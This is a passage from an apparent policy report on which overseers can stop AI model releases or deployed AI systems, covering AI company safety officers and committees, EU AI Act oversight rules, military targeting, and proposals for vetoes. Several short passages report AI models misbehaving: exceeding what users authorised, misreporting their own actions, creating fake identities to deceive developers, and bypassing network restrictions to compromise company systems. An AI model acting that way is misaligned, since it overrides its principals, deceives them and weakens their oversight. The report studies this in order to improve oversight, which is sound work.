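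In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder is harder to intimidate than a hired official, so a conflict of interest is a more likely problem than low rank. A founder gains when the company's value rises, and a chief science officer has a stake in the research he is checking. The risk manager in Landier and his co-authors' model has a similar conflict when he shares the trader's rewards. Anthropic is stricter with the outsiders who review its Risk Reports. Neither they nor anyone above them in their own organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic.

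The board could overrule or replace a chief executive who ignored the officer. According to Anthropic, directors chosen by the Trust now hold a majority of board seats, and the Trust can generally remove them. But Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before a planned sale of shares, shows that the founders will control 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters and that the chief executive's sister, Daniela Amodei, chairs the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He sees the Trust as a body for good governance, not for AI safety.

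The officer's powers also come from a document that changes often. Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, in force since 8 July, as the fifth version of the year. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Some changes have strengthened oversight. Since April, the Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). But the reviewers have 30 days to comment, so their findings may arrive after the company has acted.

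Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. At least one recipient must be an executive who does not report to the officer, and complaints about the officer must also be able to reach a board member. These rules help more when an officer fails to do the job than when the chief executive is pressing the officer to approve a model.

### OpenAI's advisers and its board committee

OpenAI gives its internal safety overseers limited formal authority. Under the company's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff examines the evidence on a model and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and may accept a risk that the group would not. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms.

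OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has much more power. The company created it in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. He left that September, when it became an independent board committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with any safety concerns.

The authority of OpenAI's safety committee became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised as a company controlled by a nonprofit foundation. OpenAI made commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had to decide whether to oppose the change. The committee stayed with the foundation and can order safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The attorneys general can therefore hold OpenAI to this veto, whereas Anthropic's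 officer relies on a policy that the board can amend.

Kolter sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation but not on the company's board, though he can observe its meetings. This gives him a reporting line outside the business. But when OpenAI reorganised, all the other foundation directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI has not published any special protection for committee members against removal.

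The committee's members are also part-time directors who depend on staff for information, much like the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request delays, but he declined to say whether it had ever halted a release.

OpenAI has since reorganised the staff the committee relies on. In July, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over as head of safety. Such an executive can settle disputes quickly, but is also accountable when a safety problem delays research. In August, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) described a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded the team assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team remained. *OpenAI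 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) then reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the division of powers in the 2025 version may not last.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind assigns safety decisions to committees. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 named three councils that might review a model with dangerous capabilities. The company would make such a model generally available only after the appropriate body had judged the safety case adequate. On paper, this requires the body's consent, but the framework didn't explain who appoints the councils or whether an executive could overrule them. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute found it still unclear which body, if any, could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

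Meta's February 2025 framework left the decision to senior leaders, after input from internal and external experts, and did not describe an overseer who could refuse. Meta has since published a fuller framework, but the institute found that the leading companies' newer frameworks sometimes still don't make clear who has the authority to decide.

| Overseer | Power over a release | Who can override | Superior | Who can dismiss |
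|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | Consent, alongside the chief executive | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group (2025 framework) | Advice | Chief executive or delegate | OpenAI's leadership | Leadership appoints members yearly; removal rule undisclosed |
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Veto | Undisclosed | The foundation's board | Undisclosed |
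| Google DeepMind: safety councils (2025 framework) | Consent, for models with dangerous capabilities | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Meta: no separate overseer described (2025 framework) | Senior leaders decide | – | – | – |

### Grading the frameworks

Two assessments have compared these arrangements across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of all twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. It gives a score, supporting quotations and reasoning for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion.

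The median score among the twelve AI companies for having an executive risk officer was 0 per cent, and only Anthropic documented a similar post. Seven of the companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who made the final decision or held a veto. By comparison, 40 per cent of the American banks that Ellul and Yerramilli studied had a chief risk officer in 1994.

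That comparison is rough, because a company can have such an officer and still score zero if its framework doesn't describe one. OpenAI, for example, has a head of safety systems. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documents may not match practice and that their scoring involves judgement. They also took their criteria from an earlier proposal that shares authors with their study, so a company with a different but workable system could score badly.

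Still, the scores for governance suggest that the gaps are avoidable. The median company scored 20 per cent, but one that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 75 per cent. Doing the same for analysing and evaluating risk would give a score of only 28 per cent. Companies can already decide who is allowed to stop a release, even if they do not yet know how to measure some dangers from AI.

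The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators, with evidence collected up to 3 June. Seven experts graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- | C |
| Meta | C- | D+ | D+ |

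The governance grade is a poor guide to an overseer's authority. Three of its four indicators concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns the company's structure and mandate. Responsibility for risk decisions is covered under safety frameworks, as one of four indicators. The reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The institute's specific recommendations are more useful. For example, it advises Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer and clarify who decides.

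### Powers that failed when tested

An overseer's published power may not work in practice. In 2022 Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models before release. Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without waiting for that review, much as the traders at Credit Suisse had not asked for the approval they needed. Microsoft first denied testing the model before the review, then confirmed it to the New York Times in 2024.

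OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The board had the formal authority to remove Altman, but it could not run the company without the staff. The dispute was not about stopping a particular model, and employees might accept a delayed release more readily than the loss of their chief executive. Even so, a board committee that wants to halt a valuable product has to consider whether the staff will support the decision.

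### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

Safety staff seem to have prevailed when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, pointed to two evaluations on which the model had done worse than its predecessor. One tested whether it kept to what users had authorised, and the other tested whether it reported its own actions accurately.

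No public account seems to identify who made the decision to scrap Astra 6.1. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) attributes the reasons to Jain and the decision to OpenAI. Under the 2025 framework, the chief executive or a delegate would have made the decision with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. The Safety and Security Committee could also have ordered a halt, or the company could have delegated the decision to Jain.

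The stop hurt OpenAI commercially. Jackson notes that OpenAI announced it just before its annual developer event, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. If the chief executive accepted a safety recommendation despite that harm, the safety staff had considerable real authority. But an AI agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done is also a bad product, so the commercial staff may have wanted to hold it back too, in which case nobody had to overrule them.

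Jain's evidence was also unusually easy to use because it showed two measured declines, whereas the testers in the GPT-4o case had only a feeling that something was off. An overseer with measured results is more likely to win the argument than one with a vague worry, whatever their rank.

However, the comparison with a predecessor sets a fairly low standard. On the day of the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's already released GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it had created fake identities to deceive software developers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had also rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rating required stronger safeguards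 but did not prevent a release.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes checks at each stage, from containing models during research to monitoring them after release. To judge the overseers' authority, outsiders would also need to know who acts on a failed check. For GPT-6.1 Astra, they could learn most of this from a dated record of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, the executives' position before they received it, and any action by the board committee.

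Jackson objects that no private company should make this decision, because it has a strong financial incentive to release the best model and its rivals may be less careful. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough. A regulator would not depend on the company for pay or promotion, but would still get much of its information from it.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei, the decision-maker, announced the pause himself, so it doesn't show whether the Responsible Scaling Officer could have imposed it on him.

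### What the resignations reveal

Two employees left the leading companies in protest in the autumn of 2026. One of them, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, resigned in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81*, also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent but considered current models low-risk. Hubinger was giving his own estimate, not the company's reply, but it suggests that people who stayed shared some of Coxon's concern.

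David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October and called its culture "broken". *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra supports the claim that it slows down, but one delayed model isn't enough to show whether Robinson is right about the culture.

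A resignation is evidence that someone found the situation bad enough to quit, but it is much weaker evidence of how much authority they had. A person might resign because they had no power to object, executives overruled them, or they disagreed with the company's whole strategy. Coxon's complaint covered two companies and the future of humanity, so a veto over a single release would have done little to address it. Neither man's reported complaint describes an executive overriding a veto.

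Outsiders learn more from a resignation when the person leaving describes a specific request and how the company responded. When Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's superalignment team in May 2024, he said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured at the time of the promise, so outsiders could compare his complaint with that commitment.

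Threatening to resign can give an overseer real authority. It worked for OpenAI's employees in 2023 because almost all of them made the threat at once. A single safety officer is easier to replace, can leave only once, and loses access to the evidence on leaving. If nobody resigns, overseers may be winning their arguments, but they may also have stopped raising objections.

### What outside rules require

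The most detailed outside obligations on AI companies' internal roles come from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose AI models.

The code asks companies to assign responsibility for severe risks at every level. A company can comply by giving oversight to a board committee or another independent body, and putting a member of executive management, such as a chief risk officer, in charge of supporting and monitoring risk management. That executive must not also be responsible for the research or product development that could create the risk. This arrangement gives the overseer a high rank and separates them from that work, but does not give them a veto.

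Chen reported that OpenAI had one executive over both research and safety. That arrangement would fit this description only if another executive did the monitoring. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets each company choose its own governance structure. Large developers must publish a framework that describes their internal governance, and the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. This could make a voluntary consent requirement enforceable. If Anthropic released a model without the approval its policy requires, California might be able to penalise it. But Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

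SB 53's whistleblower rules are its closest equivalent to tenure protection. Employers may not retaliate against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks who tell the authorities, or certain people inside the company, about a specific and substantial danger. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This partly solves the problem with the GDPR's protection, under which an employer can usually give another reason for the dismissal. But SB 53 protects only the reporting of a danger, and does not give overseers a fixed term or require anyone to accept their objections.

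Companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. In December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). A company could meet the safety-team commitment with a junior team that reports to the head of product.

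| Rule | Rank | Reporting line | Tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Describes an executive-level risk role | Separates that role from research and product development | Sets no term; forbids retaliation for reporting risks to authorities |
| California's SB 53 | None fixed | Requires an anonymous channel, with quarterly updates to directors | Sets no term; forbids retaliation for reporting serious dangers |
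| White House accord (voluntary) | None in the terms Reuters reported | None in those terms | None in those terms |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded outside evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's, and that the accord advocated similar steps across the industry. These evaluators could learn about a problem early and would not depend on the company for promotion. However, access alone would not let them stop a release, and whoever pays them or renews their access could still pressure them.

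The government expects to have minimum standards for the companies' internal controls by 31 January 2027. Those standards could still specify whom a safety team reports to and who may dismiss its head.

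## Who can stop an AI system already in use?

An AI company's safety officer can influence whether the company releases a model, but once customers are using the model, most of the people who can stop it work for those customers. They may be recruiters supervising a program that ranks job applicants, or soldiers operating a weapon.

### What EU law requires of employers

The EU AI Act sets extra rules for systems it classes as high-risk. These include tools for recruiting and managing workers, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

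The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to reject or reverse an output, and to halt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

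Article 26(2), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. Article 26 also requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

| Decision | Who can or must make it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reject one output | The overseer | A superior may reverse the rejection |
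| Halt the system | The overseer | Neither article specifies who may restart it |
| Suspend use because the system may be dangerous | The deployer | The overseer may first have to persuade managers |
| Act on a remote biometric identification, such as a face match | Two people, who must each confirm it separately | The law can exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum |

A recruiter could stop a faulty ranking tool in the morning, and a manager could restart it that afternoon. If the recruiter had given the company reason to think the tool posed a risk, the company would have a legal duty to suspend it and inform the provider and the regulator. The recruiter would then have a strong argument for keeping it off, although the duty belongs to the company.

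The two articles also don't set a rank, reporting line or protection from dismissal for overseers, and they leave the deployer free to organise its own staff. EU data protection officers have some protection from dismissal but, unlike these overseers, no power to stop anything.

The rule for biometric identification is stricter because it requires two people to consent separately. Separate consent matters if one is the other's boss, because a junior who has already heard the boss's answer may defer to it.

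### When the rules start, and what "authority" means

These duties were due to apply to recruitment tools from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The stated reasons were delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

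Many systems will be exempt for longer. If a system is on the market before the relevant date, the rules will apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer that buys a recruitment tool in 2027 and never has it substantially redesigned might therefore never have to give its overseers the authority that Article 26 describes.

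The European Commission does not appear to have defined that authority. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) help companies decide whether a system is high-risk but leave the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines. The July amendments added Article 26 to the subjects on which the Commission must issue guidance.

The Act's introductory text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, refers to the authority "to carry out that role". This suggests that authority depends on the task, not on grade. A junior recruiter who can stop the tool without asking permission could have enough authority, while a director who needs the chief executive's approval might not. But an employer could argue that access to the stop button is enough.

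According to an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies often point to an organisation chart as proof that they have assigned oversight properly. A chart can't show whether overseers have real authority, and the same is true for compliance officers.

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), recommends in its non-binding guide to Article 14 a mode that deliberately produces errors, to test whether users trust the system too much. An employer could use the same mode to test whether junior staff would stop the system. If they reported the planted errors in private but left the system running, they would have noticed the problem but lacked either the power or the willingness to act.

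### Power over the outcome

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) proposed the four conditions for an effective overseer described earlier. They call the first condition, the means to intervene, "causal power". To have it, an overseer must be able to change the system or its effects enough to reduce the risk.

An overseer lacks causal power if their only options are "pseudo-options", such as pressing a stop button that doesn't work or taking actions that their workplace ignores by default. Sterz and colleagues distinguish these from real but unattractive options, such as halting a whole production line for no reason.

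A junior overseer may have two different problems. If a manager reverses every stop, the overseer has no causal power. If the stops hold but the manager punishes the overseer for making them, the overseer still has causal power, but fear of punishment creates a conflicting interest. This weakens the condition about motivation, which Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions.

European law deals mainly with whether overseers are able to stop an AI system, and less with whether they are willing to. Sterz and colleagues conclude that Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires overseers to have knowledge and causal power, but that the Act has little that directly matches their condition about overseers' intentions. An employer could give overseers training and a working stop button while letting the manager who depends on the system decide the overseers' bonuses.

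They list 16 factors that help or hinder oversight, but rank is not among them, though they did not mean the list to be complete. The closest factor is role conflict. For example, a human resources manager must invite the best candidates and also prevent unfairness, and these duties may conflict if being fair requires inviting people who seem less suitable.

Accountability can help or hinder oversight. Overseers who must explain their decisions may pay more attention. But if they have to file a report only when they reject an output, they may accept a doubtful one because they can't put their doubt into words. An employer could reduce this bias by also asking them to explain a random sample of their acceptances.

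### Can oversight make a bad system look safe?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that giving people the power to overrule an algorithm often does little good. Of the 41 policies he surveyed from around the world, 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human input.

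His first objection is that people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong. London police officers using live facial recognition judged matches correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overruled algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, increasing detention. They were also often harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same score. Explaining an algorithm's output did not reliably help, and sometimes made people trust wrong advice more.

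His second objection is that if people can't correct an algorithm, requiring them to oversee it makes it look safer than it is. Leaders can then adopt a flawed system and blame frontline staff when it fails. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent Black man, the police chief blamed poor investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green argues that the chief and the vendors were more responsible because they chose to use it.

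Sterz and colleagues argue that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had causal power, knowledge and self-control. The Detroit detective was partly responsible because he could have disregarded the match and investigated further, but he couldn't withdraw the system from the whole department.

This difference limits Green's first objection, which concerns people who judge one output at a time. Deciding whether to stop using a system can be much easier. An officer might be unable to tell which face matches are false, but would soon see from a record of the last 50 that nearly all were. Oversight may therefore work better if overseers can see results in bulk and suspend the system, but organisations usually reserve these powers for senior staff.

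There is also evidence that frontline staff can catch errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used an algorithm to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. When a fault made the algorithm display incorrect scores, the workers were less likely to follow its recommendations, even when overruling them required a supervisor's approval. Green acknowledges this result but gives more weight to the many studies that found otherwise.

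Green proposes that a public agency justify each high-stakes algorithm in writing and show evidence that any human oversight works. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. This requirement binds the agency's leaders, so it doesn't depend on a junior employee's courage. Someone would still need the power to stop the system, because faults can appear after approval.

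The AI Act closes one loophole that worried Green. An agency could avoid a rule against "solely" automated decisions by adding an employee who approves everything. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as the law firm Arthur Cox summarises them, human involvement does not remove a system's high-risk status.

### What recent experiments measured

No published experiment seems to have varied the rank of AI overseers and counted how often they stopped or overruled the system, but recent studies address parts of the question.

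The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany on hiring and lending decisions (*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). Participants were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI system as from one programmed to be fair. In interviews, they described putting their company's interests before fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. These accounts suggest that overseers may adopt their employer's priorities without a manager telling them to, although the experiment did not vary pressure from managers.

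In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw an AI-controlled drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those with one. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that people who expect to be overruled will make less effort to learn the facts. The drone result is compatible with that prediction, but the study measured how knowledgeable participants felt, not how hard they had tried to learn the facts.

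The Allegheny study comes closest to testing the effect of hierarchy, because workers needed a supervisor's approval to override the system. But De-Arteaga and her colleagues did not randomly remove this requirement, so their results can't show how many more errors workers would have overruled without it. Green lists supervisor approval among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate.

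### Who approves an autonomous weapon?

In the US armed forces, much more senior people approve autonomous weapons. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The January 2023 version requires two reviews by senior officials, in addition to legal reviews.

| Stage | Officials who must approve |
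|---|---|
| Before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Before the armed forces field the weapon | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the Vice Chairman |

The under secretaries are Senate-confirmed civilians, and the Vice Chairman is a four-star officer, the second most senior in the country. They outrank the officers who run weapons programmes, so those officers should find a refusal hard to resist. But they all work for the Defense Secretary, whose deputy can waive the senior review, though not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need.

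Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, don't need senior review. Neither do certain supervised systems that defend bases or ships against attacks too fast or numerous for people to handle.

The directive is an internal policy, which the department can change without a vote in Congress. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack.

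During an operation, the power to halt an autonomous weapon passes to people of much lower rank. The 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate a system's functions. The weapon must also stay within the time and area that its commander and operators intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or seek further instructions from an operator.

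An operator might be a sergeant who can switch the weapon off immediately, but whose commander can order it back on. The directive does not give the operator a veto over the commander. The sergeant may refuse a clearly unlawful order, but suspecting that the software is behaving oddly would rarely justify refusal. The operator's control is therefore most useful when the weapon malfunctions and the commander also wants to stop it.

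### Less time for the lawyer

Most AI used in targeting only recommends targets and leaves the decision to a person, so the directive's senior review does not cover it. The main checks on it are the commander and the military lawyer, and the lawyer can usually only advise.

AI targeting tools can greatly increase the number of targets. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) studied the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used the Maven Smart System to combine intelligence and targeting data. In exercises, a targeting cell of about 20 people was nearly as efficient as the cell of more than 2,000 used during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps aimed to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss.

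At that speed, one lawyer reviewing every decision would have 3.6 seconds for each. Twenty lawyers would have 72 seconds per decision, but adding them would double the size of the cell. In practice, a lawyer would probably approve general rules in advance and review only the difficult cases. The lawyer's influence depends on who decides which cases are difficult. If the software sorts them, it may fail to flag the cases it has assessed wrongly.

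Software also changes the information a lawyer has. When a lawyer asks why a man on the screen is a target, the analyst may not know which signals mattered if software combined hundreds of them. But software can improve the lawyer's advice, when there is time to use it, by quickly showing nearby schools, hospitals and protected sites that a tired team might overlook.

The magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that Israeli intelligence officers had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. Its unnamed sources said they often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. If so, their check could not catch a civilian man marked by mistake. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for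 cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that supplies AI to an army can also try to limit how the army uses it. Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

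Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons in a February 2026 statement. He argued that current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, which could endanger soldiers and civilians. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to combine scattered data into a detailed picture of a person's life.

The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use, but wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. Commanders, unlike a company's executives, are accountable to elected leaders, and an army can't easily plan an operation around a supplier's view of what is acceptable.

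Since the Pentagon denied wanting either use, the dispute was largely about who had the authority to rule them out. Anthropic was outside the chain of command, so no commander could write its performance review or order it to agree. But the government was a customer and could punish it in other ways.

Courts have disagreed about whether that punishment was legal. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*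 (2026).

The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic had denied in court filings that it could switch off or alter Claude during military operations. The decision concerned the designation, so it did not settle whether AI is reliable enough to control weapons or whether Anthropic's limits were wise.

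The majority's reasoning creates a difficulty for any supplier that wants to restrain an army. To be effective by Sterz and colleagues' standard, the supplier needs causal power over how the army uses the system. But a supplier that could disable a model during a battle could put soldiers in danger, by mistake or under pressure from someone else. A purely contractual limit would avoid that danger, but the supplier would then depend largely on the army to report any breach.

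## What authority would an AI overseer need to resist pressure?

The evidence from cockpits, armies and banks may not apply to AI companies, because releasing a model differs from landing an aircraft, ordering an air strike or lending to a client.

| Decision | Time available | Does the overseer share the danger? | How soon errors show | Who bears most of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing an aircraft | Seconds to minutes | Yes | Almost at once | Crew and passengers |
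| Ordering a drone strike | Minutes | Rarely | Hours to years, if anyone investigates | People near the target |
| Continuing to trade with a risky client | Days to months | Only financially | Months to years | Shareholders, and sometimes the public |
| Releasing an AI model | Days to months | No more than the public does | Days to years | Users and the public |

Unlike a flight crew, an AI company usually has time for written objections, appeals and outside reviews. But when an AI agent is already doing damage, whoever notices needs a simple rule for shutting it down, like the airline rule that lets a first officer take the controls.

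First officers sometimes hesitate to stop a captain even though both could die. An AI safety officer who stays silent runs little physical risk, as does the executive who ignores a warning, so cockpit studies may understate how much protection an AI overseer needs. But a safety officer has time to consult colleagues, which should make objecting easier.

Errors in AI oversight can take months to recognise. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's systems. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. And if an overseer blocks a model, nobody may ever learn whether it would have caused harm, so the overseer will struggle to build a record of being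 right.

Stelling and colleagues note that other high-risk industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents, which may be impossible if an AI accident is irreversible. This is a reason for a company to decide, before it tests a model, which results would stop the model's release.

Banks remain the closest match, but a bank's directors have more reason to listen to an overseer than an AI company's directors do, because a bad trade costs the bank's own shareholders money. Much of the harm from an AI model could fall on people the AI company's board does not represent.

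A company or government could give an overseer seven kinds of authority. Each helps with different steps: noticing a danger, judging it serious, objecting, getting the decision-maker to listen, and keeping the veto in place on appeal.

### Equal rank

An overseer of the same rank as the decision-maker should find it easier to object and may be taken more seriously. The flight simulator results support this, though the captains who called more go-arounds were also more experienced. The bank studies give weaker support.

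*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) adapts a model common in finance. The first line is the researchers and product managers who build AI systems and manage the risks. The second line, the risk and compliance staff, supports and challenges them. Internal auditors form the third line and check the work of the other two. A chief risk officer would be accountable for the risk management process and report to the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Schuett advises companies not to give second-line duties to their technical safety, ethics or policy teams, which rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management.

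Giving an overseer the same rank as the decision-maker does not help if both want the same outcome. Credit Suisse's risk officers had high rank but did not stop the bank's business with Archegos. A senior overseer can also become one of the decision-makers. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer belongs to the first or second line of defense. If the officer helps to make release decisions, someone else needs to check those decisions.

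### Required consent

Requiring the overseer's consent for a release mainly makes it easier for the overseer to object, because the release can't go ahead if the overseer says nothing. It can also help the overseer notice problems, because the product team has to supply enough evidence to get an answer.

The support for requiring an overseer's consent, rather than relying on a veto, is mostly theoretical and comes from Landier and colleagues' model of a trader and a risk manager. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a rocket launch, in which the launch team asks each station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. No published study seems to have tested whether consent requirements are better than vetoes at preventing dangerous AI releases.

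A company can defeat the requirement by not asking, as Microsoft did with an early version of GPT-4, or by asking so often that the overseer signs out of habit. To avoid the second problem, Rosenbacke and colleagues would limit the stop authority to a short published list of actions:

- starting a training run above a set amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a set level of capability
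- letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment.

They warn that a company could set these limits so high that they never apply. They also propose giving every AI agent a named owner and an expiry date, after which the agent stops unless someone renews it. This would extend the consent requirement to systems already in use.

The consent could also come from a regulator. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that regulators could eventually use independent tests to decide whether to authorise high-risk models. A company's executives could not dismiss the regulator, and the same rule would apply to the company's domestic rivals.

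*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues for binding vetoes over military uses of AI research, using a simple model in which responsibility is divided among *n* people. The enforceable share of responsibility is α^(*n*−1)/*n*, where α is the chance of successful coordination per person. With six people and α at 0.95, this is 13 per cent. Adding a veto raises it to 100 per cent, but only because the model assumes that a veto always works. In practice, an overseer may not use the veto or may be overruled on appeal.

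### A direct route to the board or an outside body

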